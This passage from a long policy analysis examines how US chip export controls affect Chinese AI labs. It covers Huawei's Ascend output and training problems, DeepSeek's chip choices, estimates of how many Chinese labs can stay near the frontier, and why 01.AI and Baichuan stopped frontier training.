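Feith argues that self-reliance was Beijing's policy long before the controls. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail without comparable American export controls, so in his view Beijing would have backed its chipmakers regardless. These examples show that China can build an industry without being cut off from foreign suppliers, but not that being cut off has no effect. Chinese chipmakers must benefit at least somewhat when their customers can't buy from the market leader.

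Miller's argument about the machines is more persuasive. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the US hadn't intervened, and probably many more after that. He thinks that with government money, SMIC could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, ahead of Samsung and Intel. CXMT would also have found it easier to make HBM. But in 2025 he considered China only a marginal producer, and Huawei's largest source of dies was a front company buying from TSMC.

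Nobody can test this directly. ASML's EUV machines are hard to use, and SMIC might have needed years to use them profitably. The EUV block also predates the controls on AI chips and could have continued without them, so its effects shouldn't be attributed to the October 2022 rule. That rule and its successors account only for the limits on other machines, contract manufacturing and foreign HBM.

The evidence on memory is clearest because the effect appears in Huawei's products. Huawei put slow memory in half of its 2026 chips and is still building the older 910C from a stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers. In a 2026 defence of the controls, Asia Society called China's apparent acceleration misleading.

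Some defenders of the controls exaggerate how far Huawei trails Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote in late 2025 that even a hundredfold increase in chip production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 were equivalent to roughly 500,000 Nvidia H100s. A hundred times that would be 50 million, about half of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028 and probably well over half of its output in 2027.

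The two sides also measure different things. Feith, CFR and Epoch AI compare Huawei with Nvidia, and by that standard the controls have clearly held China back. For the number of Chinese labs, the relevant comparison is between the Chinese chips that the controls encouraged and the foreign chips they kept out. Just 4 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output would give Chinese companies as much compute as Huawei will make that year. CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce by itself until at least 2028. So far, the controls have almost certainly deprived China of more compute than they have added.

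The next two years should be a better test of Chinese chipmaking than 2025 was, because Huawei's stocks of foreign dies and memory will be gone or nearly gone. If CXMT expands on schedule, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, up from little more than 100,000 in 2026. This forecast excludes chips with slower memory or smuggled HBM. If production falls far short of it, that would suggest the controls on chipmaking machines are limiting the production of memory as well as logic.

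Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e a year by 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but several times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to Chinese companies at the start of 2026.

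## Whether Chinese chips can support more labs

A larger supply of Chinese chips can support more frontier labs only if labs can pre-train on the chips and many labs can get them. Chips that can only run inference still help a little, because a lab can use them to serve customers and use its Nvidia chips for training. But ChinaTalk estimates that running AI services in China took about 431,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in early 2026, when the country already had about 904,000 H100e of Chinese chips. Unless inference keeps growing very fast, labs will eventually have to train on the rest.

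### What training demands

Training needs much more memory than inference. For every parameter, the chips also have to store the latest correction and a running record of earlier ones, mostly at high precision. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would fill the memory of 200 Huawei Ascend 910Cs before processing any training data. The finished model fits on seven of them at 4 bits per parameter.

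Those chips also have to exchange results constantly. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, measured how long this took while training V4-Pro further on 910Cs. With a standard setup, communication took up 52 per cent of the chips' working time. About 25 percentage points went to combining results from chips that worked on different data or shared a layer, and 19 to passing results between groups of chips that held successive layers. Sending tokens to their experts took less than 8 points.

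That last figure is low because Huawei's CloudMatrix has fast internal links. *ASAP* (2026), a paper on running models on CloudMatrix, reports 400 gigabytes per second between any two of the system's 384 chips. Nvidia's H800 had the same link speed, but usually only among the eight chips in a server. Kumar and Sahu (2026), in *From Chips to LLMs*, argue that low bandwidth between chips limits Chinese clusters. That seems more likely for very large runs, because 20,000 chips would fill more than 50 CloudMatrix systems, and the links between systems are slower.

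Long training runs also lose time to hardware failures, because one failed chip usually stops the whole run, which then restarts from the last saved copy. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 20,000 H100s would stop every two and a half hours. Matching the peak speed of those H100s takes about 39,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. A run on that many chips would stop every 78 minutes, even if each Ascend were as reliable as an H100. If each stop loses 15 minutes, the H100 run would lose 10 per cent of its time and the Ascend run 19 per cent.

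Uneven chip quality could add to this. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) found that Huawei makes the 950 in many grades because only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. Chips in a training run wait for the slowest one, so a lab would want thousands of the same grade.

CANN, Huawei's replacement for Nvidia's CUDA software, includes a library of kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. Another layer translates programs written in PyTorch, the usual tool for building models, into those kernels. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes how popular software for serving models runs on Huawei's Ascend chips through a separate plugin. The plugin only partly matches the CUDA version, and how closely depends on the release.

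A new model design often needs new kernels, and training needs more of them than inference does because it also works backwards through the model to adjust the parameters. In the Shenzhen tests, V4's attention kernels took about a quarter of the computing time while the arithmetic units were mostly idle, and the backward kernel was one of the slowest. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept the units it uses more than 90 per cent busy. Switching to Huawei therefore takes more work for a lab that invents architectures, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, than for a lab with a conventional model.

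Engineers measure the combined effect of these problems as utilisation:

utilisation = useful operations per second / peak operations per second

The Shenzhen team raised utilisation from 11.7 to 34.2 per cent, partly with an AI agent that wrote faster kernels. DeepSeek's V3 run and Meta's Llama run work out at roughly 33 and 35 per cent of their chips' 16-bit peak, so a well-tuned Ascend cluster uses about as much of its capacity as an Nvidia one. But a start-up that can't spare engineers for tuning and relies on the published recipe would get only about a third as much work from the same chips.

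### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese chips have a longer record in training than their reputation suggests, though most of it belongs to Huawei.

| Model | Parameters | Stage on Chinese chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (Huawei, 2021) | 200 billion | Pre-training | Huawei's paper |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei, 2025) | 135 billion | Pre-training | Huawei's paper |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, 2025) | 718 billion | All stages | Huawei's paper |
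| Spark X1 (iFlytek, 2025) | – | All stages | Company statement |
| GLM-Image (Z.ai, 2026) | 16 billion | All stages | Job advertisement |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | Post-training by other researchers | Research report |
| DeepSeek V5 (expected 2027) | – | Pre-training, planned | Press reports |

Huawei's first entry predates the October 2022 controls, so pre-training on an Ascend was possible before most labs had a reason to try it. The 2025 models are closer to what a frontier lab needs. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model that Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascends and that is about the same size as DeepSeek's V3. Huawei's engineers simulated around 10,000 model designs to find one that suited the 910B, and raised utilisation from 18.9 to 30 per cent.

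The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that speed, training on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3 would take almost four months. Each of DeepSeek's H800s processed about six times as many tokens per second as each Ascend 910B. Most of that difference comes from the chips' peak speeds, since DeepSeek trained mainly with 8-bit numbers, and an H800's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is about five times a 910B's with 16-bit numbers.

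Huawei says the model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1, but it has an incentive to make its Ascend chips look good. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of copying a smaller Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. The paper's engineering detail is still fairly strong evidence that the chips can handle large training runs, regardless of how good or original the finished model is.

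The evidence is weaker for iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that says it trained its reasoning model, Spark X1, entirely on Chinese hardware. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this. Z.ai said in a job advertisement that it trained its image generator, GLM-Image, only on Chinese chips, but that model is far too small to show whether Z.ai could train its next GLM language model the same way.

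### DeepSeek's failed run and V4

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to its unnamed sources, Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they couldn't complete a successful run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The newspaper also cited industry insiders who complained of unstable chips, slow links between them and poor software.

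DeepSeek has not confirmed this account, but later events fit it. DeepSeek never released an R2, and in December 2025 Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* relayed a report that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

The failure is a bit surprising next to Pangu Ultra MoE, which Huawei described only three months earlier. An unsuitable model design probably wasn't the reason, because the eight fastest designs in Huawei's simulations included one with the same number of layers, width and experts as V3. Huawei's engineers knew the chip and its software much better than DeepSeek's did, so experience could explain the difference. R2 may also have used newer features that had no good kernels yet. Either way, Huawei's success with its own model didn't mean another lab could repeat it in 2025.

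The hardware behind V4 remains disputed. Kumar and Sahu cite several sources that say it was trained on a mix of H800s and Ascend 910Cs, which conflicts with the report about Blackwell chips. Their essay also calls V4 a move to a fully Chinese stack, but if part of the training ran on H800s, that can only be true of inference. All these accounts include Nvidia chips in training, so V4 should not count as a model pre-trained on Chinese hardware.

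Even inference took a lot of work. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) says DeepSeek spent months with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer rewriting parts of the model's code. Eight Chinese chipmakers had their products running V4 on the day it was released, according to Kumar and Sahu.

*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Huawei, the Shenzhen institute and two other partners later used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train V4-Pro, which means refining the finished base model. They updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, so the run had the same memory and communication problems as pre-training. But the institute used only about 10,000 examples for the main stage, which taught the model to solve planning and scheduling problems. A run that small is poor evidence that a cluster twenty times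 as large could keep working for two months.

### The job advertisements, and the evidence since

Wu and colleagues examined 1,604 job postings from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba, collected in June 2026. ByteDance was hiring someone to speed up its main inference engine with CUDA, so it was clearly still running models on Nvidia chips. In another posting, it gave priority to people with experience of Ascend or Cambricon chips, in training as well as inference. The researchers' best guess is that Chinese labs use Chinese chips fairly often for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. The exceptions they name are post-training and small models such as GLM-Image.

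Job postings show which skills a company wants but don't show how many chips it has, and a company may advertise for Ascend engineers because it hasn't yet got its chips working. Still, the conclusion is consistent with what is known about V4 and the failed R2 run.

Almost all the signs of change since June have come from DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. On 30 September DeepSeek published Ascend versions of six of its software tools. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028.

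Reports about DeepSeek's plans disagree, however. In September, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg story that DeepSeek would put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs into a new data centre for inference and had no plans to train on them. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese financial outlet's report that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Ascend chips. The Chinese text, in 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), specifies pre-training and cites several people in the supply chain. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the 950 would be the main training chip.

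DeepSeek may have changed its mind in those two months, or it may plan to train V5 on other Ascends and keep the Inner Mongolian ones for customers. People in Huawei's supply chain also benefit from such a story. But the story fits what Liang told investors, and the November rule on foreign data centres has since given every Chinese lab another reason to try. DeepSeek will probably try, but its experience with R2 suggests the first attempt may not work.

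The number of chips may not be the obstacle. Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s. If those chips ran at 30 per cent of their 16-bit speed, DeepSeek could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in just under seven weeks. A much larger V5 would take more chips or more time.

### Who gets the chips first

The size of DeepSeek's order is a simpler explanation for its reported wait of more than a year than low priority at Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so DeepSeek's 160,000 would take half a year's output. 快科技 reports in *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) that Huawei also has to serve other customers and wants to export a few chips. The data centre for DeepSeek's chips isn't due to open, even partially, until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

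The delay does hold DeepSeek back somewhat. The company has said that a shortage of high-end compute limits its V4-Pro service and that the price should fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrive in volume, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026).

Liu reports in *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that the largest customers, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, had already placed bulk orders for hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips before V4 came out in April. This agrees with Liang's remark that the big internet companies got more than his 16,000. However, DeepSeek helps to shape Huawei's future chips, according to Hess (2026) in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*. There are no comparable reports about Moonshot or MiniMax.

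Three Chinese companies, Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu, make both chips and models. Each can tune its models to its own chips, reserve some for its lab and sell the remaining chips. But Huawei has more reason than Alibaba to supply other labs. Its Pangu models aren't at the frontier, so it loses little by selling to them, and it gains users who improve its software. Shan and Patel argue that Huawei also needs DeepSeek to prove that its chips work. Alibaba has one of China's best model families, so every chip it rents to Moonshot helps a direct competitor.

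Alibaba also makes its own chips but still orders from Huawei. In September, its chief executive called the new Zhenwu V900 China's "most powerful" AI chip, ABC News reports. But all the chips that its subsidiary T-Head had sold by early 2026 equal only about 70,500 H100s, and some of those went to outside customers. Baidu's chip unit sells even fewer. For now, in-house chips can help in a shortage but aren't enough to run a frontier lab.

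### When Chinese chips would support several lineages

Chinese chips would support several independent labs most easily if Huawei remained the largest supplier and a weak model developer, and if it had chips left over after filling the platform companies' orders. It would also help if labs could switch between suppliers. At least five Chinese companies sell AI chips in volume, but each has its own software, so a lab that has spent a year tuning its training for Huawei's Ascend chips can't easily move it to Cambricon's.

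DeepSeek's published software helps other labs, as its published model designs did. A second lab that wants to train on Ascends can start from DeepSeek's kernels and may avoid much of the threefold loss that the Shenzhen team began with. But DeepSeek wrote these tools for its own architecture. Moonshot has replaced most of that architecture in K3, so it would gain less from them than a lab whose model closely copies DeepSeek's.

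Start-ups are also trying to depend less on their competitors' clouds. Wu and colleagues found job postings for data-centre work at DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and Moonshot wants to combine rented and self-built capacity. A start-up with its own data centre can buy chips directly from Huawei, if Huawei will sell to it.

If the shortage lasts, the same chips would favour a few large firms, and the situation in late 2026 looks closer to this outcome. Suppliers could pick their customers, and would probably favour those that order 100,000 chips at a time, pay early and employ enough engineers to cope with bugs. Alibaba and Baidu would keep their own chips. Huawei might keep one outside lab well supplied, most likely DeepSeek, because a single demanding partner can provide most of the feedback it needs.

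### State pooling

The Chinese government could change who gets chips. In 2022 it launched the National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to pool computing capacity across the country. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives the network's target as more than 300 exaflops by 2025, with 60 per cent in a few national hubs. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, or a billion billion operations per second. CSIS counts 4 petaflops for an H100, which would make the target equivalent to 75,000 H100s, but the chip reaches that speed only when it uses 8-bit numbers and skips zeros. If the Chinese target counts ordinary 16-bit operations, it is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s.

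Even 300,000 H100s would be at most about a tenth of ChinaTalk's national total for early 2026. The network also connects separate data centres, and the links between them are usually much too slow for an ordinary pre-training run. A small lab could use the network for experiments or to serve customers, so it might help more labs survive without helping many train frontier models.

CSIS expects Beijing to go further and concentrate 100,000 or more chips on at least one lab. It argues that national totals matter less than whether a single Chinese lab can match the largest American training runs. If Beijing ordered this, the chosen lab might come within six months of the frontier, while the others lost chips and fell behind. CSIS presents this as a Chinese planner's likely choice, not as an announced policy, and the evidence so far suggests that many buyers are placing separate orders.

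### How many labs in 2027 and 2028?

The formula for the number of labs, N ≤ fC / T, gives a rough answer if C stands for Chinese-designed chips alone. The low and high cases rest on these assumptions:

- **Stock at the start of 2026:** 560,000 H100e in the low case and 1.1 million in the high case, the ends of ChinaTalk's range for Chinese designs.
- **Output in 2026:** 500,000 or 1.1 million H100e. The low figure takes the top of the Institute for Progress's range for Huawei and adds 100,000 for other chipmakers. The high figure takes Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei and adds about 220,000.
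- **Growth in output:** 25 per cent a year or a doubling every year.
- **Use:** No chips wear out or leave the country, and labs get as much work from a Chinese chip as from an Nvidia chip with the same peak speed.
- **Share for frontier labs (f):** 30 or 50 per cent.
- **Compute per lab (T):** A lab twelve months behind needs what OpenAI had a year earlier, divided by 2.5 for better methods. The high case halves this again, for a lab with few users to serve.
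- **OpenAI's compute:** It triples in 2026, like its budget. In 2027 it triples again in the low case and doubles in the high case.

Doubling every year would put Huawei at about 14 million H100e in 2030, within the range Epoch AI considers possible under optimistic assumptions about memory. The low case would mean China's memory makers fall well short of Epoch's forecast for 2028.

| | End of 2027, low | End of 2027, high | End of 2028, low | End of 2028, high |
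|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips (C), million H100e | 1.7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Share for frontier labs (f) | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Compute per lab (T), million H100e | 2.1 | 1.05 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Labs within twelve months | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Even in the high case, Chinese chips alone would keep only about two labs within a year of the frontier. The number of labs doesn't grow between 2027 and 2028, because T doubles as fast as C. In the low case, there wouldn't be enough Chinese chips to keep even one lab that close.

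The method isn't obviously too pessimistic. Applied to all of China's compute at the end of 2025, it gives 5 to 18 labs, and the actual count was probably about nine. The high case for Chinese chips also agrees with an outside projection. The Institute for Progress forecasts that rented foreign compute will be about a third of China's total at the end of 2027, which implies about 5.6 million H100e inside the country. The high case has 4.4 million in Chinese chips, and the Nvidia and AMD chips already in China would add roughly 1.1 million, for a total of about 5.5 million.

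Including those foreign chips raises the high case to between two and three labs. Regaining access to data centres abroad would help more, but that depends on the US government.

The weakest assumption is the growth of OpenAI's compute, which could slow if the company runs short of money or electricity. If T stopped growing after 2027, the high case would allow four labs at the end of 2028 instead of two. Supporting nine labs would require T to be below about 490,000 H100e, less than a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Further gains from distillation or copied designs could lower T, but probably not by that much while American labs keep adding chips at close to the present rate.

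The result depends heavily on the twelve-month limit. A lab that trails by two years can be measured against the compute OpenAI had two years earlier, and it benefits from two years of better methods. On the same assumptions, Chinese chips could support between one and ten such labs at the end of 2028. If the substitution hypothesis comes true by then, the number of labs one to two years behind is more likely to grow than the number at the frontier.

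## Other reasons for leaving frontier training, and the case without controls

Of the fifteen organisations in the count, only 01.AI and Baichuan have clearly given up frontier training. Under the concentration hypothesis, both stopped because chips were scarce. But they also faced a price war, cautious investors and free models as good as their own. Start-ups in the United States and Europe gave up frontier training at about the same time, although they faced no export controls.

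### 01.AI

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's Chinese business, founded 01.AI in 2023. In May 2024 the company released a large model, Yi-Large, and was planning a bigger one, Yi-X-Large. It dropped that plan in May or June, according to Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), a translated interview from the Chinese outlet LatePost. In mid-December 01.AI told its pre-training and infrastructure teams it was reassigning them, and by the end of the month Alibaba had offered jobs to the pre-training staff, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*. About 60 people were involved, according to sources quoted in Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*.

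Lee gave LatePost three reasons for the change. He thought that only large companies could keep developing very large models, that bigger training runs were bringing smaller gains, and that start-ups now had to show they could make money. He guessed that going from 100,000 chips to a million might bring only as much value as 300,000. He brought up access to chips later, when LatePost pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic build their own large models to teach their smaller ones. He answered that Chinese companies couldn't easily do the same because they had limited access to chips and raised far less money than American companies.

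Three months earlier, however, in October, he had told TMTPost (2024) that "financing and chips will not be a problem" if China's six leading start-ups had the talent and determination to pre-train. By then he had abandoned Yi-X-Large. A founder has reason to reassure investors before a retreat and to blame outside conditions after it, so neither statement is strong evidence of why he retreated.

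Lee put the cost of 5,000 to 10,000 chips at $200 million to $300 million a year. 01.AI's revenue in 2024 was a little over 100 million yuan, or $14 million, so a cluster of that size would have cost 14 to 21 times its revenue.

The controls may have raised that cost. 01.AI rented all its chips from cloud companies. Lee's figures work out at $30,000 to $40,000 per chip per year, or about $3.40 to $4.60 an hour, while DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800. Some of the difference could be a premium for scarce chips, though Lee may also have included staff and other costs. But cheaper chips alone would not have made Yi-X-Large affordable, because even at $2 an hour, 10,000 chips would have cost $175 million a year, about 13 times 01.AI's revenue.

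By March 2025, 01.AI was customising DeepSeek's models for companies in finance, games and law. According to The Decoder, Lee said only a developer with hundreds of millions of users could justify pre-training, and named Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and ByteDance.

### Baichuan

Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, announced in April 2025 that the company would concentrate on medicine. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) describes this as an attempt to survive in a market that DeepSeek had transformed. DeepSeek can't be the whole explanation, because Baichuan released its first medical model, M1, in the same month as DeepSeek's R1 and must have started work on it earlier. DeepSeek's success may still have influenced the later decision to build M2 on Alibaba's Qwen instead of pre-training another model.

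Baichuan was in a better financial position than 01.AI. At the end of 2024, investors valued Baichuan, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot at more than 20 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion) each, according to Liu (2025) in Caixin Weekly. Baichuan could probably have raised money for another base model, but it had less reason to train one when Alibaba was giving away Qwen, a good model that Baichuan could adapt for doctors. A shortage of chips would also have made adapting Qwen attractive, so the switch doesn't show which cause mattered more.

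### The price war

DeepSeek's V2 model was so cheap to run that it set off a price war in May 2024. On 15 May ByteDance priced its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens, reportedly 99 per cent below the industry average, according to CDO Magazine. Six days later Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5, and within four hours Baidu made two of its models free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Kelly Le reported in the South China Morning Post that Alibaba's cuts covered nine models.

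To earn $200 million a year, a company would have had to process about 200 billion tokens a day at Qwen-Long's old price and about 8 trillion at the new one. KrASIA explains that large companies could accept such low prices because they used the models to attract customers for their other cloud services. A start-up that mainly sold access to its models had no such income. Lee said on the day of Alibaba's cut that 01.AI would not join the price cuts, and he gave up Yi-X-Large at about the same time.

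The price war also suggests that chips were not the tightest limit in the spring of 2024, since companies would hardly have cut prices by 97 per cent to attract more work if chips had been. Labs gave up pre-training when access to models was becoming cheap, well before the worst chip shortage, and no well-known Chinese lab is known to have done so during the shortage of April 2026. This evidence is not conclusive, because pre-training needs a large connected cluster, and such clusters could have been scarce even when there were plenty of chips for answering customers.

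Some survivors also had customers whom the price war affected less. Wu and colleagues found that almost three quarters of Z.ai's 2025 revenue came from running models on its customers' own hardware, and that it was looking for customers among government bodies and state-owned companies. MiniMax earned 73 per cent of its revenue abroad, much of it from consumer products such as a companion app.

### Scarce money and free models

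Hetzner (2024) reported that Lee had warned in March 2024 of a coming "reckoning" for unprofitable AI companies. Chinese start-ups had little money to survive one. According to Wallstreetcn, ByteDance was planning to spend $7 billion on AI models in 2025, more than all the leading Chinese model start-ups had raised in total. Even China's large companies spend much less than American ones. Chan (2026) notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

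The US government contributed to the shortage of money as well as the shortage of chips. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that train the largest AI models, a plan the White House announced in August 2023. The rule is separate from the chip controls, but blaming the lack of capital on purely Chinese causes will understate the effect of American policy.

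Lee also told LatePost that no company should insist on pre-training once its results were no better than those of open models. In January 2025 he thought Yi-Lightning, 01.AI's cheap and fast model from October 2024, was still worth keeping. About two months later he was calling DeepSeek his company's main bet.

The cost of keeping up was also rising, as OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. A start-up with enough money to train one good model in 2023 might not have had enough to compete in 2025.

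A lack of talent is a less likely cause. According to The Low Down, DeepSeek's founder said in the leaked investor meeting that training people would resolve the shortage of AI staff within two or three years. Chinese labs also hire beginners. Wu and colleagues found that technical job postings at Chinese labs asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 at American labs.

### The money came back

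Public money has helped keep the number of labs high. Chinese provinces compete to have a leading AI company of their own and subsidise local firms, according to Wu and colleagues. This may be one reason Chinese AI jobs are split among Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, while about 85 per cent of jobs at leading American labs are in San Francisco. A province that wants its own leading AI company has little interest in a merger that would move the company to another city.

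Private money returned in 2026. Semafor reported that Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in the second week of January, just before Chinese AI leaders warned that the American lead was growing. Each company raised more than $500 million, enough to pay for about two years of a cluster the size Lee had described. Moonshot had raised $500 million shortly before. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round in mid-2026.

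Z.ai's shares had risen by more than 1,100 per cent by mid-July, according to Fortune (2026). At times the company was worth more than 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars ($127.6 billion), about 1,200 times its revenue for the previous year. It could have raised about $1.3 billion by selling new shares worth 1 per cent of that value. But such a price can fall quickly. Z.ai's shares lost 40 per cent in two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

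The two clear exits came while start-ups were short of money, and most of the remaining start-ups raised large sums before the chip shortage became severe. If funding had been as scarce in 2026 as it was in 2024, the chip shortage might have led more of them to leave frontier training. The funding may have hidden some of the controls' effect.

### Start-ups in the United States and Europe

American and European start-ups could buy any Nvidia chip they could afford. Several well-known ones still stopped competing at the frontier in 2024.

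| Company | Money raised or announced | What happened in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection (US) | about $1.5 billion | In March, Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff |
| Adept (US) | about $415 million | In June, Amazon hired the chief executive and part of the team |
| Character.AI (US) | about $190 million | In August, Google hired the founders, and the company began to rely more on other developers' models |
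| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | more than $500 million | By September, it had turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI |

The most striking case is Inflection, which planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, slightly more compute than DeepSeek reportedly had in mid-2026. It said its last major model before the Microsoft deal came close to GPT-4. But it had no product that could fund the next round of training, and its leaders joined Microsoft, which could afford it.

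Adept and Aleph Alpha, which could not blame export controls, gave explanations much like Lee's. Adept said that continuing would have taken a lot of effort to raise money for its models. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business.

The exit rates don't suggest that Chinese start-ups were worse off. Eight prominent American and European start-ups were training their own large language models in 2023: the four in the table, plus OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. Half of the eight left frontier training. Of China's seven best-known start-ups, two left and StepFun's position is unclear. These lists are short, and a different choice of companies would change the rates.

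The comparison has other weaknesses. Western start-ups also struggled to get H100s in 2023, so they don't show what would happen with unlimited chips. The controls may have helped them by leaving more of Nvidia's output for American and European buyers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could also afford attractive offers to entire teams, which may have caused exits that would not have happened in China.

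Chinese start-ups had some protection at home because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. A Chinese lab can therefore win customers there without having the world's best model, while Adept and Inflection had to compete directly with OpenAI from the start. This difference alone could explain why a larger share of the Chinese start-ups survived, and without the controls the share might have been even larger.

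The Western cases show that a start-up can leave frontier training despite having plenty of chips, but not that 01.AI or Baichuan would have left if they had had better access to chips. Lee seems to have thought that costs would reduce the number of labs with or without controls. In March 2025 he predicted that three large developers would remain in China (DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance) and four in the United States, according to TechNode (2025). His forecast for China has been much too low so far, since probably nine Chinese labs are within twelve months of the frontier.

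### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the two Chinese exits with what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Explanation | When labs should leave | Which labs should leave | Reason they should give | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | After October 2023, and especially in 2026 | Labs without their own chips or cloud | They can't get chips | Partial for 01.AI; no known exit during the 2026 shortage |
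| Price war | From May 2024 | Labs that mainly sell access to models | Models don't earn enough | Good for 01.AI, weak for Baichuan |
| Scarce capital | In 2024 and 2025 | Start-ups without a rich parent | They can't pay for the next model | Good for 01.AI, partial for Baichuan |
| Free open models | From September 2024 | Labs whose models are no better than free ones | Adapting a free model is cheaper | Good for Baichuan; also fits 01.AI's later use of DeepSeek |
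| Rising training costs | Gradually, in every country | Small labs | Only very large companies can keep up | Good for 01.AI and the Western start-ups |

The column for the kind of firm that left is the least informative, because both firms were start-ups and every explanation predicts that start-ups will leave before Alibaba or ByteDance. Timing is more useful. 01.AI dropped Yi-X-Large seven or eight months after the October 2023 rule had stopped sales of the H800, which is consistent with the controls being the cause. But it also did so within weeks of the price war, which fits competition as the cause better.

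The causes can also work together. If a shortage makes chips more expensive to rent, a lab's money runs out sooner, and an investor who doubts that the lab can get chips may not fund it at all. A founder would then truthfully say that money was the problem, although the controls had made it worse. With only two clear exits, nobody can separate these effects statistically. Money and competition were probably enough to drive 01.AI out of frontier training, though the controls may have made it leave sooner. Free models were most likely the main reason Baichuan left, though this is less certain.

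### What econometric studies have found

There seems to be no econometric study of how the chip controls affected the number of Chinese frontier labs. Such a study would be hard to do because the rules applied to every company in China on the same day, leaving no unaffected Chinese companies for comparison.

The Entity List is easier to study because the US government adds companies one by one. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used financial records from 2012 to 2024 to compare listed Chinese companies with similar ones that were not on the list. Their method is called difference-in-differences:

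effect of listing = change among listed companies − change among comparable unlisted companies

If the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, the subtraction removes everything that affected both, such as a recession. Because companies joined the list in different years, the study calculates the effect separately for each year's group and averages the results. It also weights the unlisted companies to resemble the listed ones.

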